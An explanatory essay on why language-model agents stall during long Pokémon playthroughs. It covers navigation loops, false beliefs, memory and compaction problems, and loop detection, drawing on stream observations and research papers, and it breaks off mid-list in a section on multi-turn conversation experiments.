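# How language models get stuck in long game playthroughs, and whether the same failures appear in long tasks outside games

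## How a language model plays a long game, and what counts as a stall

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, can play a video game if a developer connects them to an emulator, a program that imitates a game console. Since February 2025, developers have streamed such playthroughs of Pokémon, a series of role-playing games from the 1990s, on the live-video site Twitch. A single playthrough can take hundreds of hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an essay by long-time viewers of the Claude stream. The models also lost a lot of time. Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one office building and months in one mansion, where it kept taking actions but made almost no progress.

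In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey of Anthropic, who built the first of the streams, says he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar case in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026. Most tests grade a model's answers to single questions, whereas a game lets researchers follow its reasoning and its progress toward a goal over a long stretch, which is closer to the work people now give these systems.

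### The game

In *Red* and *Blue*, the player steers a character across a map of square tiles. The map has towns, routes between them, and caves and buildings that work as mazes. The character collects creatures called Pokémon and trains them by fighting. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating each gym's leader. With all eight badges, the player can cross a last cave, Victory Road, and face the final opponents.

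Much of the map starts out closed. Some doors open only if the player has a particular key item, such as the Card Key, which lies on the floor of an office tower called Silph Co. Other obstacles require moves that a Pokémon can learn. Cut removes certain small trees, Surf carries the player over water, and Strength pushes boulders, some of which have to end up on floor switches. Occasionally the player has to talk to someone to progress. One early Claude run ended because the agent never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. A player at a dead end may need to find an object, cut down a tree or talk to a person elsewhere on the map. It can also make sense to leave an obstacle and come back later, since the order of events is partly free.

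An agent can circle a cave with little penalty for as long as someone pays for the computing. The game has no time limit, and when all of the player's Pokémon faint, the character reappears at a Pokémon Center, a healing station, with badges and items intact.

### The cycle of play

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software around the model, which supplies its observations, tools, memory and instructions, is the harness (some writers prefer "scaffold"). One turn of the loop is a step, and in Hershey's project, Claude Plays Pokémon, a step goes like this:

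1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds data from the game's own memory, such as the character's coordinates and the tiles it can walk on.
2. The model receives this together with its instructions and the record of recent steps, and writes out its reasoning, often a paragraph or more.
3. It ends with a request to a tool. It can ask for button presses, or give a coordinate on the visible screen and let a navigation tool walk the character there.
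4. The harness carries out the request in the emulator, takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts over.

Engadget describes a typical step from early 2025, in which the model writes a few sentences on why the character should flee from a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, and then presses one button. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it does not see the character walk or hear the bump when the character hits a tree. It has to work out from the next screenshot and its data whether the last press did anything.

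Playing this way is slow. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a viewer's essay from 2025, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 40 hours to complete 10,000 steps, or about 14 seconds a step. The amount of play in a step also varies. Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences of button presses in one step, and one commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* suspects that it pressed more buttons than its predecessor despite taking fewer steps. Step counts can be safely compared only between runs that used the same harness.

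### What the agent can remember

A long playthrough produces far more text and images than fit in the model's context window, which is the most it can process at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the history so far, the harness clears the history, and play continues from the summary. The harness for Gemini did this roughly every 100 actions in mid-2025. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Pokémon is full of such details. For example, a player might find a locked door on the first day and its key on the fourth.

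The agent can also write notes to a store outside the context window and read them later. Anthropic cites Claude's Pokémon notes as a success: Claude kept tallies over thousands of steps, mapped explored regions, and listed which attacks work against which opponents. Viewers report more mixed results. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them, and Claude didn't do so reliably until Opus 4.5, many months later.

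Notes matter this much because playing does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. A child who plays for a week gets better at the game without writing anything down, but the agent has to rediscover anything that is not kept in its context window or notes. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form new memories and has to keep track of life on paper. The comparison holds for events within the game, but the weights do contain a good deal of general knowledge about Pokémon, because the training data included walkthroughs from the internet. An agent can therefore know that Erika is the fourth gym leader but have no record of the corridor it left an hour ago.

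People often run several of these things together under the word "long". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, separate them:

- The horizon belongs to the task, and is the number of decisions in sequence that it requires.
- The context length belongs to the model, and is how much it can attend to at once.
- Long-term memory belongs to the whole system, and is whether information from one step is still available many steps later.

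Task length, window size and lasting memory can vary independently. A harness can carry a task of thousands of steps through a small window by summarizing heavily, while a system with a huge window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. The distinction helps in diagnosing failures. If an agent searches the same room twice, compaction may have removed its record of the room, or the record may still be in the window and the model failed to use it. A larger window could help in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second, since Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills up, an effect known as context rot.

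### The streams and the rest of the evidence

Most of the material comes from three projects. Hershey runs Claude Plays Pokémon at Anthropic. Joel Zhang built Gemini Plays Pokémon and Jonathan Verron built GPT Plays Pokémon. Both are freelance developers, and Mint reports that both later had some support from the AI companies. Claude's harness has stayed comparatively plain, with the annotated screenshot, the short-range navigation tool and a notes system; for a time a second copy of Claude also criticized the play. Zhang's 2025 harness supplied much more. His description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists a text map that fills in as the agent explores and two more copies of Gemini, one instructed to find paths and the other to solve boulder puzzles. Another copy criticized the play every 25 turns. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls the instruction to explore crucial.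 When GPT-5.1 played the sequel *Pokémon Crystal*, it had a similar self-filling map, markers it could place on the map, and a navigator. Zhang has since finished the game with progressively weaker harnesses.

The streams were public, and viewers logged the step at which each model reached each point in the game and wrote essays on what they saw. These essays are the richest source on how stalls unfold, but they come from a handful of enthusiasts, some anonymous, who mostly describe one run per model. Luck greatly affects a single run. Gemini, for example, once failed an area called the Safari Zone because its inventory happened to be full. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten complete playthroughs, which might take a year, and new models would be out by then.

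The harnesses also changed. Zhang adjusted his during Gemini's first run and then started again with the improved version, which probably explains why published figures for Gemini's completion of *Blue* differ. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* gives 813 hours for the original run, while the figure elsewhere is 406. A harness's label is also an unreliable guide to what the model sees. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a 2026 blog post, examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots, although several were described as doing so.

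Reports from the companies add inside knowledge, but the companies have an obvious interest in the result. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic introduced the project and praised Claude 3.7 Sonnet for trying multiple strategies and questioning its assumptions on the way to three badges. Soon afterwards, viewers of the public stream watched the same model take 78 hours to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon. The two accounts are compatible, since earlier Claude models had done far worse.

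Controlled studies are few. *Research Notes*, an informal write-up from 2025, tested models from three companies on versions of one basic harness. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set up a competition on *Pokémon Emerald* with fixed milestones and human times for comparison. The average person reached and beat the first gym in 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner did so in 18 minutes. No leading model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness. The study stops at the first gym, but the stalls that lasted weeks all came much later in the game.

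### What counts as a stall

A stall is a long stretch in which an agent keeps acting but gets no closer to its goal, even though it could make progress. A stall has no minimum length, and identifying one takes some judgment.

Slow play is easy to mistake for a stall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 steps, perhaps 140 hours, for its three badges, while a website that collects playing times lists 26 hours for a person to finish all of *Red*, though commenters on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* object that this figure comes from keen players who completed the game. Every step is slow, including the useful ones, so total time does not show how much of the delay was stalling. GPT-5.1 took 108 hours to play *Crystal*, about three times as long as a person, but it used only 9,454 steps, which leaves little room for very long stalls. Milestones are a better guide than hours, but they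 can also mislead. An agent that walks back and forth in the same patch of grass for a thousand steps reaches no milestone, but it is still making progress if it is training its Pokémon for the next gym.

Telling a stall from a task beyond the model's ability is harder. The clearest evidence of a stall is a later success by the same model in the same harness. Opus 4.5 circled one gym for about four days and then left. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately found the tree it had to cut, so it could evidently have done the task all along. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 got through Victory Road, and viewers disagree about the reason. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* says the models could not see the floor switches, which would make this a limit of ability. A commenter who watched the run replies that Opus 4.6 did notice the odd-looking tile but often dismissed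 it as decoration. If so, Opus 4.6 had a way forward, and its failure was at least partly a stall.

A crash is different because the emulator freezes, or a fault in the harness makes progress impossible whatever the agent does. A crash can still be hard to recognize from outside. Zhang planned to step in only if a system limitation left Gemini "hard-stuck", and warned that it might take weeks before he decided that it was. The agent's own account is unreliable too. In the run that ended at Bill, Claude complained that the game might be broken, though it only needed to talk to him.

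People get stuck in Pokémon too. One commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalls being unable to leave the first room at age eight or nine, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to exit. Others replied that a person starts trying new things much sooner than Claude does. That seems right for the stalls that lasted weeks, though nobody has measured it.

The stalls follow four patterns. In a navigation loop, the agent keeps returning to the same places without learning anything new or making progress. A persistent false belief is a wrong claim about the game that the agent keeps acting on after evidence against it has appeared ("belief" here means what the agent writes and acts on, and implies nothing about inner experience). Errors in notes and summaries carry a wrong claim past compaction or lose a correct one. In goal fixation, the agent pursues only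 one goal or method when alternatives would serve the whole task better.

One pattern can cause another. An agent that is wrong about where the exit is will search the same rooms repeatedly, which fills the context window and triggers the next compaction. If the summary includes the wrong idea but leaves out the failed attempts, the agent resumes with the same error and no record of the evidence against it. Claude's third public run in early 2025 showed part of this sequence. Its Pokémon all fainted in Mt. Moon, the game returned the character to a Pokémon Center on the near side of the cave, and Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave. It then deleted its notes on the route.

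## Navigation loops

On its second public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a fairly simple maze with a few cave levels and a few trainers to fight. On the third run, it had been in the same cave for 24 hours straight when *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* appeared. The essay describes Claude trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and often failing because it did not understand why its button presses had no effect. Claude also inched along solid walls looking for exits where none could exist, and kept taking the obvious route, which is a trap, because the correct one was longer.

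In a navigation loop, the agent typically returns to a fork it has seen before. Either the earlier visit has dropped out of its context window, or the record is still there and the agent doesn't use it, so it reasons about the fork as if it were new. Because the screen, the instructions and the model are all the same as last time, the agent reasons in much the same way and picks the same branch, which leads back to the fork.

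Places in a cave are hard to recognize because one stretch of rock looks like another. Claude's harness supplied the character's coordinates, but the game numbers the tiles of each map separately, so the same coordinates can occur on several levels of one cave. The agent therefore also has to keep track of which level it is on.

### The ledge in Cerulean City

An agent can also fall back into a loop after finding the way out. *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*, a GamesRadar report by Van der Velde, describes Claude's attempt to leave Cerulean City. The route south leads through a house and down a path on the right. Claude spent dozens of hours on this, finally got through the house, and then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city. Ledges in Pokémon only work in one direction, so it could not climb back up.

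Claude had jumped because it wanted to talk to a character outside the gym. Van der Velde thinks it had almost certainly talked to this character already, given how long it had been in town. If so, Claude's problem at that moment was that it had forgotten or disregarded the conversation, since it had just found the route. Soon afterwards it got stuck in a back garden whose exit is not visible on the screen. It stood next to the exit for a while and then walked off to the west.

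Because of the ledge, one poor decision meant repeating a whole lap. Other features of the game have the same effect. The move Dig, for example, takes the player straight out of a cave. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* points out that Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that knew Dig in its winning run. Its party was full of Pokémon that could not learn the move, and it later threw away the item that teaches it. The commenter believes that digging out of Victory Road would have wiped out all progress there, so lacking Dig may have helped.

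Later Claude models got past Mt. Moon much faster. Opus 4.7 finished all of *Red* in 325 hours, about four times as long as 3.7 Sonnet had spent in that one cave. Claude Fable finished the remake, *FireRed*, in just over 50 hours, though only short, edited videos of that run are public. *on getting unstuck*, an essay prompted by Opus 4.7's success, attributes the change to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, rather than a single breakthrough. According to the essay, these improvements eventually made Claude just good enough, with some help from tools such as saving a screenshot for later.

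### How long a loop lasts: an illustrative example

A little arithmetic shows how a small cave can take days. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose one lap of the loop takes L steps. The agent can see that it is repeating itself only if its usable history is longer than L steps. If the history is shorter, it no longer includes the last visit to the fork when the agent returns there, so the agent can't tell the new lap from the first.

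Compaction makes this worse. If it summarizes the history every 100 steps and a lap takes 60, the full record covers a whole lap only during the last 40 steps before each summary. A lap of 150 steps never fits, so the agent would have to rely on the summary mentioning the fork.

Suppose each lap of the loop takes L steps, and on each lap the agent has a chance p of making a new choice that gets it out. Escape then takes 1/p laps on average, or L/p steps. With a lap of 200 steps and a chance of 1%, that is 100 laps, or 20,000 steps, which would take 80 hours at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pace of about 250 steps an hour. This is close to the real 78 hours because of the numbers chosen here, so the match is not evidence about the actual run. But a short memory and a strong tendency to repeat the same choices are enough to produce a stall of that length.

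Luck also matters a lot. If the chance of escaping on each lap is p, the chance of still being stuck after k laps is (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that is 37% after 100 laps and 13% after 200, so two runs of the same model could easily leave the cave several days apart.

Forgetting alone does not produce numbers like these. At a fork with four branches, one of them right, an agent that remembers nothing and chooses at random gets out after four laps on average. An agent that remembers which branches it has tried and rules them out needs 2.5. An agent that needs 100 laps is forgetting what it tried and also picking the same wrong branch most of the time. Either better memory or more varied choices would help it.

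*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* makes a similar point, that Claude would do better with more exploratory actions and fewer carefully reasoned but shortsighted ones. The essay at first also claimed that random button presses had already beaten the game. The author withdrew that claim after commenters argued that purely random play would take an absurd amount of time, because the game has too many bottlenecks and too many ways to lose progress. Some randomness is still useful at a fork.

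People seem to have a higher p. One commenter on the essay, who played Pokémon as a child without knowing English, estimates that a person tries something else after about five similar failures at most. The commenter adds that people soon walk around without thinking about it, so they notice the one point that blocks progress, whereas every step takes Claude the same effort.

Engadget's interview with Hershey suggests that models had already improved on this by early 2025. He says Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still act on a wrong guess for some hours, but previous models would "kind of go on doing that forever", which corresponds to a p close to zero in the example.

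### What notes and a map change

A note such as "the left branch after the second ladder leads back here" survives compaction, so it can help however long the loop is. But it helps only if the agent writes it, reads it on returning, and recognizes the place it refers to. After the second run, Claude's developers added a system of short-term and long-term text files. A viewer whom *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes thought the files improved navigation. But Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon again on the next run, the one in which it deleted its route notes.

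A map that the harness fills in is more dependable, because software marks each tile when the character steps on it and the agent does not have to remember to. The effect of such a map is hard to isolate in the big streams, where everything else changed too. A much simpler agent allows a cleaner comparison. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained a neural network with about a million weights and no use of language to play the opening minutes of *Red*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that earn rewards. In one test, they trained a version that saw only the game screen and another that also saw a mask marking the tiles it had already visited, each for 300,000 time steps.

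The version with the mask repeated itself less:

| Measure, per episode | Screen only | Screen and visited tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Different positions visited | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| Share of the starting town explored | 12% | 41% |
| Steps per different position | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Oddly, the share explored more than tripled while the number of positions rose by only 41%, perhaps because the two measures cover different areas. But the direction is the same in every row, which is more informative than the exact size of the gain.

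A map of visited places stops an agent from searching them again when the goal is somewhere new, but it is much less useful when the route crosses familiar ground. After Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, the stream kept running, and Gemini wandered back into Mt. Moon and got lost. According to a viewer, the finished map seemed to make things harder, because unexplored areas had led Gemini the right way on its first visit and now there were none left.

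### How past actions make the next one more likely

The agent's history can also keep a loop going. A language model learns in training to continue text in the most likely way, and it readily picks up patterns from examples in its context window. This helps when a person supplies good examples, but in a long task most of the examples are the agent's own earlier actions. If the history shows the agent turning left at a fork five times, turning left again is a natural continuation.

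*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that the models it examined paid strong attention to the matching parts of their previous responses while producing a new one, and that this went along with imitating those responses and exploring less. The effect grew with the length of the context, and even in an identical state, a model imitated its earlier responses more when given a longer history. The paper uses this difference to train models toward the less repetitive choice, and reports better performance across eight agent environments and a research task.

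An agent needs a long history to notice a long loop, but the same history may make it more likely to keep repeating the loop.

Repeating a harmless action is one thing, and repeating a mistake is another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in the history cause further errors. Their task is deliberately trivial:

1. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words.
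2. On each turn it is given a word from the dictionary and looks up its number.
3. It adds the number to a running total and reports the new total.

The task requires no planning, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake before turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

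Some failures of this kind would occur even if a model's accuracy stayed constant. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is about one half (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns don't explain the drop.

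The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

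Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were no better at handling errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped consistently as the researchers added more errors.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were the exception. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept their accuracy even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models favor correct results over likely continuations. Another possibility is that the setup helped by removing the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model approached each turn afresh.

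Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, so that exception should cover it, but it went in circles in Mt. Moon anyway. We therefore can't assume that self-conditioning, as measured in the addition task, explains those loops. However, *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that current reasoning models are not immune to the influence of earlier mistakes. When their context contained a wrong solution, their next attempt tended to contain errors with a similar structure, even when the context explicitly marked the solution as wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context each helped somewhat, but neither restored the performance of a model that started without a wrong solution in its context.

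The two results probably differ because the tasks do. In the addition task, the earlier answers belong to other turns, and the thinking models did not refer back to them. In *Contextual Drag*, the wrong solution is an earlier draft of the answer the model is now trying to give. An agent returning to a fork where it has already gone wrong seems closer to the *Contextual Drag* case. It also can't ignore its history, because it needs to know where it has been. Rewriting a Pokémon agent's history at such a fork would test this directly.

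Some evidence comes from less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues went through failures that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants). One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because, as Sinha and colleagues say, judging which steps are correct is subjective in such tasks. Their search also included cases such as misjudged progress, which need not involve loops.

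Telling a model to check its own work does not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers asked models to verify the previous total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. This is safe in the addition task, where the model needs only the last total, but an agent circling in a cave would no longer see that it had already walked the same loop. Notes or a map can help by recording that the left branch leads nowhere, without keeping a long transcript of the agent's earlier attempts.

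### Loops in systems without language

Continuing text may be part of why language models loop, but a system that produces no text can loop too. One example is Jev, a decision model that chooses from a list of options. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), a report for Tom's Hardware, relays the developer's account that Jev finished the game in under a week but crossed one ladder 124 times in ten minutes, or about once every five seconds.

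The run is weaker evidence of what a decision model can do by itself, because Claude Opus 5, a language model, coached Jev through its dead ends, and the project's log of changes grew to 474 entries. A separate Jev playthrough also depended on outside direction. Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide", although the line also advertises his company's product guides. The figure of 124 crossings, too, comes only from the developer, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate this kind of failure.

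The agents in *PokeRL* also looped, and the causes are easier to see. In early experiments, some agents paced between two tiles because each move earned a small reward. Others mostly pressed the A button or did nothing, which together made up about 60% of all actions before *PokeRL* added penalties. Without a record of visited tiles, agents kept returning to areas they had already explored.

A system can get stuck in a loop without using language. Any system, whatever its size, that chooses its actions only from its current view, and always makes the same choice in the same view, will loop forever once it returns to an earlier view, unless something in the game changes. Language models have an additional tendency to repeat what is already in their transcript, but unlike simpler systems, they can also write down what they have tried and reason about it.

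### Detecting a loop

A harness can detect loops without relying on the agent to notice them. The simplest method is to count how often the agent returns to the same state. In Mudireddy and Patibandla's system, an agent receives a small penalty after visiting a tile more than three times and a larger one after more than five visits. The system also penalizes the agent for repeatedly returning close to an earlier position.

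Such counts are misleading when repetition is useful, as when the agent trains its Pokémon in one patch of grass. Any junction in a cave will also get many visits. In a boulder puzzle, the character may stand on the same tile as before even though the boulders have moved and the agent has made progress. Including the boulders' positions in the definition of a state fixes this last problem, but adding more information can also hide loops. If the state includes the health of the player's Pokémon, a single random battle makes an otherwise identical lap look new.

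Repeated actions are another sign that an agent is stuck. *PokeRL* checks the last 20 actions for patterns such as alternating between two buttons. This catches an agent that is jammed in a menu or pacing on the spot. It can also flag legitimate play, because a long conversation requires pressing the same button repeatedly. Like an agent with a short memory, the detector misses long loops, because a 200-step lap does not repeat within 20 actions.

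A third approach is to raise an alarm when the agent has seen no new place for a long time. This detects loops of any length, even if the route varies slightly. It gives false alarms during training, during long battles, and when the agent has to walk back through familiar areas to use a key. It also misses cases where the agent keeps exploring new places that have nothing to do with its goal.

With its loop penalties switched on, *PokeRL* cut the share of episodes containing a loop from 41.2% to 4.7%, in samples of 1,000 episodes each. The definition of a loop favors the system, because an episode counted if the agent visited one position more than ten times or set off the action detector more than 20 times, which is almost the same behavior that was penalized. The trained agents left the house in about 65% of episodes and reached the tall grass in about 60%. Mudireddy and Patibandla give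 no matching figures for agents trained without the loop penalties, so it is unclear how much the reduction in loops helped the agents progress. They also give no false-alarm rate.

These penalties act during training, but a language model in a live playthrough is no longer learning, so its harness can only change what the model sees next. A warning that it is going in circles is easy to add, but the results in *Contextual Drag* suggest that it may not be enough if the failed attempts stay in the model's context. Clearing them while keeping a short list of the routes already tried seems more promising. Jev's developer used more computation and had a second model work out the way past the dead ends.

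## False beliefs that last for hours or weeks

An agent can fail to make progress even if it never repeats a route, because a false belief can lead it to search for something that does not exist or ignore something it needs. Such beliefs caused some of the longest stalls on the Pokémon streams. They can come from the training data, a rule the agent applies too broadly, or an expectation that changes what the agent reports seeing on the screen.

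### An item from another game

In *Red* and *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, he wants Tea, an item that does not exist in the originals. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded several times while playing *Blue* that it needed the Tea, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

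Most of Gemini's belief was correct, since the guard was thirsty and the right item would get the character past him. What Gemini saw at the gate fit both versions of the game, so going back to the guard could not reveal the mistake. A model can easily confuse the two games because a walkthrough of *FireRed* describes largely the same towns and people as a walkthrough of *Red*.

Models drop other false beliefs from their training data quickly. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. The streams use versions of the game with added color, in which the Center in Cerulean City also has a blue roof, and viewers say that every model mistakes it for the shop at first. Claude Opus 4.7 walked past a building with "Poké" on its sign and decided it was the shop. When it later found the real shop, it checked a saved screenshot and worked out that the earlier building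 was probably the Center. The real shop was direct evidence against its belief. An agent looking for the Tea never finds evidence that clear, because a house without the Tea doesn't rule out the next one.

The prompt for Gemini's second run told it to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard its knowledge of events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. This worked at least in part, and Gemini avoided several false beliefs from other games. But the Gemini team thinks the prompt may also have hurt Gemini's play in a few critical places by making it use less of its correct knowledge. Such knowledge can help a lot. Viewers attribute Gemini's early lead over Claude to its having memorized that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side.

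The harness also changed between the two runs, so it is hard to say how much the prompt helped. The prompt covers only beliefs that Gemini brought to the game. *Gemini 2.5* traces other fixations to the goals Gemini set for itself during play and to the second copy of the model that criticized its moves. Telling the model to treat remembered facts as guesses, and to check them before spending hours on them, might keep more of their benefit than telling it to ignore them.

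### The Card Key in Silph Co.

The Card Key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of Silph Co., which has eleven floors and many locked doors. Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, and it often failed to notice them even though the harness marked them with a small text label. It checked and rechecked the floors for weeks. On the rare occasions when it saw the Card Key, it often dismissed the key as an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the key up on one trip, for no reason that viewers could see.

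The search took just over 50,000 steps, while the whole run up to that point had taken 29,000. At the run's average pace of about 160 steps an hour, the search would have taken more than 300 hours.

Viewers do not explain where the belief came from. Opus 4.5 probably overgeneralized, because most of the items lying around in *Red* are potions and other minor supplies, and a player who ignores them usually loses little. But in an earlier dungeon, it had already collected an exception, the Lift Key, which a defeated enemy drops.

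This belief lasted for a different reason than the one about the Tea. Gemini kept trying and failing to get the Tea, so it received some evidence against its belief. Opus 4.5 could walk past the Card Key without anything going wrong, because it had to pick items up to learn that some of them matter. Picking up an item takes only a step or two, but an agent that believes the items are worthless has no reason to do it.

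Opus 4.5 still had the habit after it found the Card Key. In the Safari Zone soon afterwards, it left behind the Gold Teeth, an item on the ground that the player trades for the move Strength, and had to come back for them much later. Opus 4.6 did far better and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 had spent in Silph Co. alone. But one viewer noticed that Opus 4.6 also paid little attention to items, and that it overlooked a floor switch because it mistook the switch for an item.

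### Seeing the elevator

The Lift Key operates an elevator in the Rocket Hideout, an underground maze where some floor tiles have arrows and push the character in that direction. After hours of searching, Opus 4.5 announced that it had found the elevator, but it was looking at a pair of tables. Elsewhere in the maze, it mistook a gray wall for the elevator, even though it had seen the real one earlier. The real elevator does look odd, and one viewer compared it to a rug.

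Opus 4.5 also missed things it did not expect. At one spot near the elevator, the elevator was to the right, but the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to the left. Opus 4.5 stood there dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five visits, and lost about 9,000 steps. It also tried to step onto green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, though it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere in the maze.

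That last detail suggests that poor vision was not the whole problem. Viewers suspect that Opus 4.5 relied less on the image when it thought it was close to its goal. But they watched a single run, and the area near the elevator may be harder to read. The behavior had largely faded by Opus 4.7, but that model also had better vision, so the comparison does not show whether poor vision was the only cause.

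Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Theory of Space*. They let models explore three connected rooms containing twelve objects, either through images or through text such as "chair is front-left and near". Then they secretly moved or turned some of the objects and had the models explore again. The models often kept the old positions on their maps even after directly observing the new ones, which the researchers call belief inertia. It was particularly severe with images but also occurred with text, where the models had no images to misread.

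Besides keeping outdated positions, the models often replaced correct positions with wrong ones while exploring rooms where nothing had moved. After each turn, the researchers checked whether an object's recorded position was at least as accurate as before. GPT-5.2 passed 68% of these checks with text and 56% with images.

### Why failed attempts do not correct the belief

An agent can hold on to a false belief through repeated failures, because each failure could also mean that the idea was right and the agent carried it out badly. Opus 4.5 had correctly linked the move Cut to getting into Erika's gym, but it spent part of its four days there trying to cut through the roof. Each failed attempt could have meant that it was standing on the wrong tile or facing the wrong way. Models playing Pokémon make such mistakes all the time, so this explanation is often reasonable.

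A calculation shows how slowly failures of this kind should change a careful reasoner's mind. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure of a belief, so the odds are 99 to 1 that it is true. If the belief is true, an attempt still fails 80% of the time because the agent plays clumsily. If the belief is false, every attempt fails. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, so after n failures they are

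99 × 0.8^n to 1.

After 10 failures the odds are still about 10.6 to 1, so the agent should be 91% sure. After 20 they are 1.14 to 1, and after 21 they are just below even.

The result depends heavily on how clumsy the agent is:

| Chance that an attempt fails even if the belief is true | Failures needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 95% | 90 |

A model with better vision and control should therefore give up false beliefs sooner, even if its reasoning is no better, because it has fewer other explanations for a failure. Some failures have no other explanation. On Cycling Road, a quirk in Gemini's harness once trapped it on a tile that it could not leave by walking. It tried an Escape Rope and the move Dig, both of which the game blocks there. After four hours it tried the move Fly, which worked.

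Twenty-one attempts might take an afternoon, so the calculation does not explain a stall of several weeks. But the calculation assumes that the agent remembers every failure and that each one is new evidence. If the agent repeats an attempt with the same flaw, the second failure adds very little evidence. If compaction removes the record of failures after every ten attempts but keeps the belief at its original strength, the odds never fall below about 10.6 to 1. A note that records the belief as a fact can have the same effect.

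Testing an alternative is often faster than waiting for the old belief to fade. If Gemini had given the guard a drink, that one success would have corrected its belief. But it would have had to consider the drink while it was still fairly sure about the Tea.

### Early assumptions in conversations

Experiments show that models also stick to early assumptions in conversation, a simpler setting. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces of information. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school math. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

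The experiment compared three ways of giving a model the same task:

- The model received the original instruction all at once.
- It received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list.
- It received the pieces over several turns from a simulated user, who revealed at most one per turn. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

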